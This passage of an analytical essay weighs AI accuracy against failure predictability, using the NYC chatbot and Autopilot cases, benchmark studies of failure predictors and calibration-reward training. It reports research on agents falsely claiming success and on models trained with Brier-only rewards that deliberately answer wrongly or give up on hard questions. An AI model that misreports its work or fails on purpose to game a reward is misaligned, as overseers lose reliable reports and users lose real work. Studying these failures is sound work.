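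The chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after the first reports. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget cut, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that the city had taken it down by 4 February. The reporting contributed to this, because a member of Mamdani's transition team had read it and proposed the cut, but the city acted only after a change of mayor and a budget gap.

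This case is weaker evidence for the severity objection than the Autopilot crashes are. The newsrooms' tests showed what the chatbot told people, but not how many businesses followed its advice or what that cost them. The city also knew only that certain topics produced bad answers, not task by task when the system would fail. The delay may have had little to do with AI. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had poorly managed the whole digital project that included the chatbot.

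### Who bears a predictable failure

Predictable failures may also be unfairly distributed. Suppose a speech-recognition service fails on 10% of calls. If the failures are random, every caller occasionally has to repeat a request. If the service instead fails on every call from people with a certain accent, who make 10% of the calls, its accuracy is the same and its failures are predictable, but those people can never use it.

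The excluded callers might try another company's service, but it may fail them too. A team led by Connor Toups and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford studied this with records of commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes 11 datasets covering text, images and speech, with three commercial systems for each and a total of 1.7 million data points. The team measured how often all the available systems were right or wrong on the same input, and compared this with how often it would happen by chance.

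If three systems each fail on 10% of recordings and their errors are unrelated, all three will fail on about one recording in 1,000. If they fail on exactly the same recordings, the figure is 100 in 1,000. In every setting, the Stanford team found that the systems succeeded together or failed together more often than they would by chance. When one system became more accurate, it improved mainly on cases that other systems already handled correctly. Waiting for more accurate systems may therefore do little for the people whom every system fails.

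The team also examined 656 skin lesion images that three AI models and two dermatologists had assessed. The models were all right or all wrong more often than expected by chance on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such racial disparity. When all the models fail on an image, a dermatologist may still get it right.

These findings don't show that predictable systems treat people less fairly than accurate ones, because the Stanford team did not compare systems by predictability. A highly accurate system can also concentrate its few failures on one group. The vendors may not have foreseen the pattern either. Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University, commenting on the study, said they may not know that their systems are all failing the same people. An advocate of predictability can add that a failure has to be predictable before anyone can notice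 who is harmed by it and send those people to someone who can help.

But handing callers with the accent to a human burdens them as well as the operator. The earlier calculations added h for each hand-over, regardless of who bears that burden. If these callers always wait 20 minutes for a human while everyone else gets an instant answer, the predictable system may be unacceptable even if it has the lowest total cost. A buyer needs to check the number of hand-overs and missed failures for each group as well as the total.

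### The gap between foreseeing and preventing

Advocates can reply that Tesla and New York's failure to act on what they knew is not an argument against knowing it. If Autopilot's failures had been random, the NTSB could not have recommended keeping it off certain roads. Autopilot already used GPS, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs to determine the type of road, so Tesla could have blocked it on those roads, much as operators of driverless taxis restrict where their cars can go. New York could have stopped its chatbot from answering housing and employment questions on the day it learned of the wrong answers.

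I think this is right as far as it goes.

The reply defends foresight, but a buyer choosing between two systems has to ask how often people will act on it. Suppose that in the 1,000-task example, people act on only 80% of the predictor's flags and let the system do the other flagged tasks. Missed failures rise from 10 to 48, and the predictable system is the best choice only when a missed failure is as bad as about 3.5 to 17 hand-overs, instead of 2.6 to 77. If people act on 60% of the flags, that range almost disappears. Below about 53%, the predictable system does more harm than the accurate one.

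A limit built into the software avoids much of this problem, because users don't have to decide on each trip whether to heed a warning. NTSB member Christopher Hart made a similar point in a statement attached to the Williston report. He wrote that few owners read the manual, and those who do may forget it or test how far the car can go. He added that the road at Williston was arguably a "highway", so even a careful reader could have misunderstood the instruction. The case for the predictable system is therefore much stronger when the seller enforces the limits than when users have to remember them.

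### Harms that leave no record

These cases do not show how often people act to prevent failures they foresee, because investigators and journalists choose cases in which something went wrong. If a carmaker blocks a feature on roads with junctions, the NTSB has no crash to investigate, and a city that tests a chatbot and quietly drops it seldom makes the news. People could therefore heed most warnings and still leave a long list of ignored ones.

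Crash records also lack a reliable count of miles driven. Tesla responded to the NTSB in 2017 by saying that Autopilot significantly increases safety (Fortune, 2017). A count of deaths cannot refute this claim without the number of miles driven and a fair comparison with other driving. NHTSA found that Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash, because its cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police report.

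Comparing carmakers would be a better test. Many of their systems had the same blind spot for crossing traffic. If some carmakers restricted their systems to suitable roads and others did not, the difference in crashes per mile would give an idea of how much acting on a foreseen failure reduces crashes. But most of Tesla's competitors learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims, so NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of rates. In 2017 the NTSB had asked NHTSA to require all manufacturers to report, in a standard format, crashes and miles driven with automation switched on, which would have made the comparison much easier.

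## Benchmark tests: how well failures can be predicted

Someone who accepts that warnings are valuable may still object to choosing a less accurate system to get them. The owner of the more accurate system could keep it and add a better failure predictor, which would give both fewer failures and advance notice of many of them. This works only if the predictor meets a high standard.

### What the accurate system needs

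If a missed failure is 20 times as bad as a hand-over (c = 20h), the predictable system's ten missed failures and 230 hand-overs in the same 1,000 tasks add up to a total loss of 430h. The total is 1,000h if people do all the tasks and 2,000h if the accurate system does them all.

Now give the accurate system a predictor that scores every task. Suppose that the scores of the 100 tasks it will fail follow a normal distribution, and that the scores of the 900 it will get right follow another with the same spread, centred d standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.7 means that d is 0.74. If the user hands over every task that scores below t, measured from the centre of the failures' scores, the total is

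cost = 20h × 100 × [1 − Φ(t)] + h × [100 × Φ(t) + 900 × Φ(t − d)].

The first term is the cost of missed failures and the second is the cost of hand-overs. The total is lowest at t = 1.38, where the predictor catches 92 failures but also flags 664 tasks that the system would have got right. The missed failures cost 168h and the hand-overs cost 756h, for a total of 924h. A user who has bought both the AI system and the predictor therefore saves less than 8% compared with giving all the work to people.

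At an AUROC of 0.94, d is 2.20. The best threshold catches about as many failures as before but wrongly flags only about 200 tasks, and the cost falls to 444h. The accurate system matches the predictable one at an AUROC just above 0.94. The table gives the same calculation for two other severities.

| Cost of one missed failure | Predictable system, first predictor | Accurate system, AUROC 0.7 | Accurate system, AUROC 0.84 | Accurate system, AUROC 0.94 |
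|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5h | 280h | 470h | 370h | 257h |
| 20h | 430h | 924h | 695h | 444h |
| 100h | 1,230h | 1,000h | 937h | 688h |

The standard is this high partly because the predictable system's predictor was so good. With the weaker predictor from the time calculations, the predictable system takes 1,040h at c = 20h, and the accurate system beats it with an AUROC of only 0.7. If both predictors produce normally distributed scores, the predictable system needs an AUROC of about 0.80 to match an accurate system at 0.70, and about 0.91 to match one at 0.84. The predictable system fails twice as often, so its failures need to be noticeably easier to predict, but they don't need to be perfectly predictable.

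### Simple predictors on 41 models

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested simple predictors on their benchmark, PredictaBoard. It contains the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Three of the models are versions of GPT-4o and the other 38 are open models.

The predictors used only the text of each question, not the model's answer or its internal workings. The researchers turned the text into numbers in four ways, from counts of short word sequences to a commercial embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then trained three classifiers on each version: two forms of logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Each classifier learned from which training questions one model had answered correctly, then estimated that model's chance of answering new questions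 correctly. This gave 12 predictors for each of the 41 models, or 492 pairs of predictor and model.

Most pairs had an AUROC slightly above or below 0.5, and only a few came close to 0.7. No way of representing the text was consistently best. The team also fine-tuned small language models as predictors, but these performed worse than the simpler predictors.

The share of questions that a user could keep depended heavily on the error limit. At a limit of 20%, the best pairs kept a large share, because the best model already answered 75% correctly and the predictor only had to remove enough failures to raise that to 80%. The share dropped sharply at 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for every predictor at stricter limits. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the best pair for casual use was not always the best for careful use.

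The researchers then applied the same predictors, without retraining, to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning questions. The usable shares were lower, calibration was worse, and different pairs ranked highest, partly because the benchmark has no BIG-Bench Hard results for GPT-4o.

The team examined the worst errors of the predictor for one GPT-4o version. Of the questions the model got wrong, those the predictor had given the highest chance of success were mostly short, and many looked straightforward. The correctly answered questions with the lowest predicted chance of success were long and often about law or engineering. For example, the predictor gave the model a 35% chance on a question about carrying cash across the Canadian border, which the model answered correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these errors to the model because they consider the predictor's estimates reasonable.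 An objector could answer that the predictor had only the text of the question to work with.

### Does the trade arise among real models?

All the best pairs in PredictaBoard used models from the top quarter in accuracy. If the most accurate models also leave the user with the most usable answers, the buyer does not have to give up accuracy for predictability.

This result arises partly because the usable share favours accurate models. Even with a perfect predictor, a user can keep few answers from a model that is usually wrong. AUROC doesn't have this bias, yet the predictors with a high AUROC were also for accurate models. One likely reason is that weak models get many of their right answers to multiple-choice questions through lucky guesses, which can't be predicted.

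But the plot of AUROC against accuracy has two clusters, and the relationship reverses within the cluster of accurate models, where the more accurate ones tended to be harder to predict. A buyer with serious work to do would choose from that cluster. PredictaBoard therefore gives little support for swapping a strong model for a weak one, but it doesn't rule out giving up some accuracy for predictability when choosing between two strong models.

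### Predictors built on task demands

Predictors had done better on narrower work. In the GPT-3 study that Zhou and colleagues describe, a predictor screened out 46% of the failures while losing 1.5% of the correct answers. It was a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, and it used features of each data-formatting task and of the model, such as the model's size and how many worked examples it had been shown. Screening saved money and raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 69%, but almost a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

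The study covered four sizes of GPT-3, whose average accuracy rose from 52% to 69%. The predictor's Brier score improved from 0.144 for the smallest model to 0.125 for the largest. Both scores are about 42% lower than the baseline of always predicting the model's average accuracy, so in this case accuracy rose without making failures harder to predict. The models' own confidence predicted failures slightly better, with Brier scores from 0.122 to 0.096, but it is available only after running the model.

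A more ambitious approach describes what each task requires and learns which requirements make a given model fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced it, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Nature*. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge. A nineteenth measure recorded how hard the answer was to guess. Five people rated a sample of the questions, and their agreed ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. For each of 15 models, a random forest then learned from the model's results which ratings went with failure.

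The predictor based on ratings of what a task demands had an average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models, of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. It scored 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from training and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A predictor based on word embeddings fell from 0.81 on the first test to 0.48 on the last, slightly worse than guessing, and a fine-tuned language model fell from 0.84 to 0.69. Ratings of a task's demands therefore seem to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks much better than its wording does.

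However, the rise from PredictaBoard's 0.7 to 0.84 overstates the progress. The embedding-based predictor scored 0.81 here, although it resembles the ones that did poorly in PredictaBoard. A collection of 20 benchmarks includes easy and hard ones, so a predictor can probably score well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. That would not help if all of a user's tasks came from one source.

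Two OpenAI models from 2024 are an example of the trade between accuracy and predictability. The o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, is more accurate than GPT-4o but harder to predict, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
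| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Applying the earlier formula to each model's overall accuracy and AUROC gives a rough estimate of which model costs less. On 1,000 familiar tasks at c = 20h, o1 costs about 781h and GPT-4o about 858h, so the more accurate model is cheaper. On new benchmarks, o1 costs about 974h and GPT-4o about 939h, so the less accurate model is slightly cheaper. At c = 5h, o1 is cheaper again, at 654h compared with 734h for GPT-4o. Trading accuracy for predictability can therefore lower costs with real models, but in this case only on unfamiliar work where failures are fairly severe, and there neither model saves much compared with the 1,000h that people would cost.

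The researchers attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks partly to their test data. The 20 benchmarks overlap too little in what they demand, and they contain too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, the objector can expect broader and harder tests to produce better predictors without any change to o1.

Measuring a model's tendencies as well as its abilities may also improve predictions. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) studied tendencies such as aversion to risk or a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure, so they estimated the range that suits each task. Using both abilities and tendencies gave better predictions than using either alone. But the team deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other and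 wrote easy questions whose outcome would depend on these tendencies, so the gain on ordinary work could be much smaller.

### Predictors that read a model's activations

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A predictor can read them after the model has received a question but before it starts answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such predictors, known as probes, on mathematics and programming questions.

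Results varied widely between models. On programming problems, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for a small Qwen model that solved only 14% of them, but 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that solved 77% to 79%. Much of the Qwen score did not require looking inside the model, since a predictor using only which words the question contained reached 0.86.

GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort, which allows a comparison between more and less accurate versions of the same model. On mathematics, going from low to high effort raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. At c = 20h, the same formula gives about 874h for low effort and about 950h for high effort, so a user with this probe would do better with the less accurate setting.

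A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 0.79 at low effort and 0.76 at high effort, which brings the costs to about 859h and 782h. This supports the objector's case. The information about coming failures was still in the model, and with a better predictor the user no longer has to give up accuracy. The evidence is thin, though, because the same probe scored only 0.67 at medium effort, and each figure is an average over three tests, one of which has just 30 questions.

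Probes also seem to predict what people find hard better than what the model itself will get wrong. On a set of school competition problems, the correlation between a linear probe's predictions and difficulty for human students was at least 0.83. The correlation for the model's own success rate was at most 0.64, and for GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort rose.

Earlier probes had similar trouble with mathematics. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, those in *No Answer Needed* (2025) did well on factual questions but had an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school-level word problems. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) tries to predict other kinds of failure. It forecasts the activations a model will have while answering, and uses the forecast to estimate the chance of unsafe or deceptive replies. For every group of behaviours tested, at least one kind of forecast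 beat a probe that read the prompt directly, but the best kind varied by group.

This method works from the prompt, so it gives the same estimate for all four of a model's answers to that prompt, even if only one of them is unsafe. Randomness in the model's behaviour therefore limits how accurate any predictor of this kind can be.

Customers of closed commercial models can't read the models' activations, so the developer would have to build the predictor or provide its estimates.

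### Predicting the failures of agents

Agents are harder to test because each attempt is expensive. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, note that one evaluation run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs $350 to $500. They modelled the chance of success as

P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They estimated a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution.

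On new tasks from four benchmarks used in training, the best predictors had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.84. On two benchmarks withheld from training, the best AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.74. For new pairings of a familiar model and a familiar scaffold, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93, but other agents had already attempted the same tasks, and a user with a new problem has no record of such attempts.

The user doesn't have the reference solution either, since the agent's job is to find one. With only the problem description, the best predictors scored between 0.71 and 0.79. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also finds that success is predictable, but it too uses features of the reference solution.

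Even these figures overstate how well the predictors work, because they pool the results of many agents. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a predictor can reach a respectable AUROC using only the agent's identity and no information about the task. *DARE* (2026) cites a demonstration by Krsteski and Meyer in which a predictor that rated every task as equally difficult reached 0.715. In the tests by Ge and colleagues, a baseline of this kind scored 0.66 to 0.73 on new tasks. For a buyer with a single agent, the baseline would score exactly 0.5, the same as chance.

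Pooling across tasks is less of a problem here, because a user choosing which tasks to hand over mainly wants to know which ones are hard. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) separately measures how well a monitor can tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones, which matters for deciding whether to stop a run halfway.

Ge and colleagues also fitted their model to all the results, including those it then had to predict, which gave an upper limit for their approach of between 0.92 and 0.95. The accurate system in the 1,000-task example needed 0.94 to match the other system, so it would need a predictor about as good as one already fitted to the results it predicts.

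Failures are easier to predict once the agent has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on a task they have failed. In customer-service tests, a simple text classifier detected these false reports with an average AUROC of 0.91, even for models not in its training data. The eight models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the training data left out a type of business, such as airlines, the best classifier averaged only 0.70 on it. This method also comes too late to prevent harm if the agent has already sent money or deleted a file.

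So far, agents' own confidence signals predict failures no better. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found AUROCs of at most about 0.73. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's forecasts of which of 100 mathematical conjectures it could settle had an AUROC of 0.72, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.91.

### Improving the predictor or changing the system

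The objector's strongest point is that a predictor is easy to replace. A firm that trains a bad one can discard it and still have its accurate model, whereas a firm that chooses a less accurate model is left with the extra failures if its predictor works poorly. Training a predictor can also take very little computing time. The predictor based on rated demands took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor and was no better on familiar tasks.

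Collecting failures to learn from is the hardest part. Most of these predictors need results from the model whose failures they will predict, and firms now replace their models every few months. More accurate models also produce fewer failures. A test of 10,000 tasks yields 1,000 failures at 90% accuracy but only 100 at 99%. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a predictor shared between many models needs fewer results from each, and the detector of false success reports worked well on new models. A change of model may therefore hurt prediction less than a change in the kind of work. The AUROC of the predictor based on task demands fell by 0.09 on new benchmarks, and the detector scored 0.2 lower on new types of business than on new models.

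Prediction saves less when failures are more severe. At c = 20h, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.84 reduces the accurate system's total to 695h, compared with 1,000h for people. At c = 100h, the same predictor saves only about 6%, because the user must hand almost all the work to people to avoid the few failures it can't distinguish from successes. These figures assume normally distributed scores, and a predictor with the same AUROC would save more if it could identify a large group of nearly certain successes.

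Calibration also matters because the user needs to know where to set the threshold. The predictor based on task demands gave chances of success that differed from GPT-4o's actual success rate by an average of 1.4 percentage points on familiar tasks and 5.8 points on new benchmarks. At a severity of 20, the user should hand over every task with a chance of success below 95%, so a 5.8-point error can put many tasks on the wrong side of the threshold.

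Advocates can add that better predictors also help the predictable system. Improving the accurate system's predictor from 0.70 to 0.84 seems to favor that system decisively, but improving the predictable system's predictor from 0.80 to 0.91 makes the two level again. Better predictors therefore support the objection only if they help most where prediction is now worst. The flexible probe on GPT-OSS-20B did this, but ratings of task demands did not, since they left o1's failures much harder to predict than GPT-4o's on new benchmarks.

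The objection holds for the models tested so far when the work is familiar and failures would be of low or moderate severity. In those cases, the more accurate model, used with the best available predictor, is usually the better choice. For unfamiliar work where failures would be severe, the objection depends on a predictor that nobody has built yet. But the predictable system in the example, with 95% of its failures flagged, is just as hypothetical. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models rated on task demands, and its AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83.

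## Model and training experiments: whether predictability must cost accuracy

Better predictors can't make every failure foreseeable, because some failures are random. If a model succeeds on a random 70% of its runs of a task, for instance, no predictor can get below the Brier score of 0.21 calculated earlier. Only changing the model or how people run it can lower that limit.

### The noise floor

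Let p be the chance that the system succeeds on a task and q the predicted chance. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is the predictor's own error, which is zero when q equals p. The first term remains however good the predictor is, so the lowest possible score over many tasks is the average of p(1 − p), called the noise floor.

Two systems with the same accuracy can have very different floors. A system that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a floor of zero, while one with a 70% chance of success on every task has a floor of 0.21. Always predicting the average accuracy also scores 0.21, so no predictor can improve on that baseline for the second system. In general, the gap between the baseline and the floor equals the variance in the probability of success across tasks.

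In the 1,000-task example, the accurate system fails 100 times. Suppose it always fails on 50 of the tasks, and the other 50 failures are spread evenly at random over the remaining 950. A perfect predictor flags the first 50 tasks but can't tell which of the others will fail. At a severity of 20 (c = 20h), the total is 1,050h, made up of 50h for hand-overs and 1,000h for missed failures. That is more than the 1,000h for giving every task to people, and the predictable system's total was only 430h. To match the predictable system, the accurate system could have at most 17 random failures among its 100, even with a perfect predictor.

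Random failures do less damage when they are concentrated. If those 50 random failures all fall on 100 recognisable tasks where the system succeeds half the time, the user can hand over those tasks along with the 50 certain failures. The 150 hand-overs total 150h and catch every failure, although 50 of them are false flags.

The floor applies only to predictors that see the task before the system attempts it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that an answer is already right or wrong once the model has given it. A predictor that reads the answer could in principle be perfect, but with agents its prediction may come too late.

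A developer could also remove the randomness by making the software always give the same output for the same input. Every p would then be 0 or 1, and the floor would be zero. But if a slight rewording can turn success into failure, users are no better off, because they don't know which wordings work.

### Two years of more capable agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more predictable as they have become more accurate. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated tool failures. They used twelve measures of consistency, robustness,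 predictability and safety.

One of these, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). A buyer can therefore estimate the noise floor by subtracting the consistency score from 1 and dividing by 4, so a score of 0.6 implies a floor of 0.10. With only five runs per task, the consistency score is slightly too high. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0 but will average 0.2, so the buyer would have to multiply the estimated floor by 1.25 to correct it.

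Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only a little. Outcome consistency was low for every model, even though the team had minimized randomness in the models that allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Rewording the instructions still greatly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA.

The team measured predictability by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration improved clearly in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures, measured by AUROC, did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. It generally improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that, for most models, using confidence to choose which results to keep was still no better than chance. Many agents' confidence now roughly reflects how often they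 fail but not which tasks they fail, so it is little help in deciding when to hand over a task.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. This gives some support to choosing a less accurate system, but a model can also be consistent because it always fails. The team saw this on GAIA's hardest tasks, where some models with low accuracy had high consistency.

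Rabanser and colleagues concede that a model that never failed would remove the need to predict failures. They expect agents to keep failing, because researchers design harder benchmarks as capabilities grow. That reasoning works for a research lab but less well for a firm whose work stays the same. If a firm only processes invoices, a better model may make so few errors that nobody needs to predict them.

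Without a predictor, the accuracy at which it makes sense to rely on a system for everything depends on how severe its mistakes are. Accuracy must be above 95% at a severity of 20, and above 99.9% at a severity of 1,000. The redundancy argument is therefore strong for routine work where mistakes do little harm, but weak for work where a single mistake would be very harmful.

### Systematic and random error

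Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They split it as

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the systematic part and variance the random part. A model that picks the same wrong answer in every run has only systematic error, while one that picks a different answer each time has mostly random error.

When answers are either right or wrong, the error on a task is 1 − p. It splits into a systematic part, (1 − p)², and a random part, p(1 − p), which is the noise floor again. For a task with a 70% success rate, these are 0.09 and 0.21. The random share of the total error is the chance that a failed task would succeed if someone ran it again. Hägele and colleagues used a measure of this kind for coding, based on which software tests passed, and one based on answer probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

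The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. In every setting, the random share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the team also compared runs of the same question. Longer-than-usual runs had a clearly larger random share but about the same accuracy.

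As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their total error fell on questions of every difficulty. The random share of that error fell on easy questions but held steady or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that descends step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models came closer to the target, and their systematic error shrank much faster than their random error.

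A larger random share of failures limits what a better predictor can do for the accurate system on hard tasks. It may also partly explain why o1's failures were harder to predict than GPT-4o's. The number of random failures can still fall, though, if total failures shrink faster than the random share grows.

The same study found ways to reduce random error without giving up accuracy. Setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced the random share of error for every model except Sonnet 4. Letting a model reason longer by design had a different effect from a run that happened to go long, perhaps because a model with a larger budget has learned to check and correct its work. Averaging several answers had a bigger effect. With o4-mini on difficult science questions, averaging E answers cut random error to about 1/E of its original size and left systematic error unchanged.

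Majority voting works in a similar way. If five independent runs vote on questions with two possible answers, a 70% chance of success on one question rises to 84%, and a 30% chance on another falls to 16%. The noise floor falls from 0.21 to 0.14 on both questions, because the system gets closer to always succeeding on the first and always failing on the second. The user pays for five runs instead of one but doesn't have to accept a weaker model. Voting is much harder for agents, because they can't easily reverse a refund or restore a deleted file before the next attempt.

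### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which doesn't penalize confident guesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this training harms calibration, even when accuracy improves, because developers don't measure calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became more overconfident during standard training. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from 0.88 to above 0.98.

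Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a stated confidence q, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly reports q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model earns most by giving its best answer and stating its true chance of being right.

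The team trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several short texts, and separately on mathematics. The table compares the new reward with standard training. Its last column shows the alternative of keeping the standard model and training a second model to judge its answers.

| Test | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, confidence reward | Brier, standard | Brier, confidence reward | Brier, standard with a second model |
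|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Other tasks, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Other tasks, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The largest loss of accuracy in the table is 1.6 points, and in one case accuracy rose. Most of the large improvement in the Brier score comes from calibration. The standard model's score of 0.37 on HotpotQA is what it would get by claiming certainty about every answer. If it always stated its average accuracy instead, it would score about 0.235. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the trained model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but not very well.

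The last column supports the objection that developers should keep the accurate model and improve the predictor. On familiar tasks, the second model did about as well as the confidence reward and did not change accuracy, though the user has to run two large models. On unfamiliar tasks, the confidence reward was clearly better after HotpotQA training, but the two methods tied after mathematics training.

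This training mostly teaches the model to report how likely its answer is to be correct, which it does only after answering. The training isn't designed to make the failures themselves more regular, so it is closer to building a failure predictor into the accurate system than to choosing a system whose failures are predictable.

### When the reward does cost accuracy

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that using the Brier score as the only reward can destroy a model's accuracy. If a model has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model can therefore earn the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this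 way, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. Careless training can thus produce a system that is predictable because it almost always fails.

A milder mistake makes a model give up on hard questions. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for honesty is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately failing those questions. With this reward, accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some evidence removed fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The same reward did almost no harm on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

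Accuracy stayed within about two points of standard training when the Brier term was counted once, as Damani and colleagues counted it. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards never make deliberate failure worthwhile. One reward that passes their test still cut accuracy on the easier problems of a mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%, so passing it doesn't guarantee that training will go well. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) recommends giving calibration a small weight at first and raising it as correct answers become more common.

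Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell even with the reward that Damani and colleagues designed. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reward cut accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%, and on a set of programming problems it cut accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the first drop is about two problems. Across five mathematics tests, average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, from 57.4% to 56.5%.

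They offer a proof of why the two goals conflict. Suppose the model is overconfident, but its more confident answers are still right more often than its less confident ones. A training step can then improve calibration by making the confident answers rarer, which lowers average confidence but also reduces accuracy. This is compatible with the p² result, which describes the best solution training could find. The conflict arises before training reaches that solution, and real training may stop early or get stuck.

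The proof assumes that each answer has a fixed confidence. The conflict disappears if the model can change its stated confidence without changing the answer. Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning only for being correct, and the confidence statement only for being accurate. The target for that statement is partly the success rate over several attempts at the same question, which is an estimate of p.

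The next table applies the cost formula from the benchmark tests to their AIME results. It assumes 1,000 such problems, normally distributed confidence scores and a severity of 2, and that a person redoes every rejected answer. Having people solve all the problems would cost 1,000h.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Model's own statement | 40.0% | 0.56 | 1,000h |
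| Standard | Probabilities of the generated text | 42.5% | 0.74 | 890h |
| Combined reward | Model's own statement | 32.8% | 0.82 | 900h |
| Separate rewards | Model's own statement | 41.6% | 0.91 | 750h |

The combined reward looks worth its seven-point loss of accuracy only if the models are judged by their own statements. A user who can read the probabilities that the standard model assigned to its own text does equally well without that loss, and separate rewards beat both. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that another method improved calibration on six benchmarks while matching or exceeding the accuracy of standard training.

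### Training behaviour that is easier to forecast

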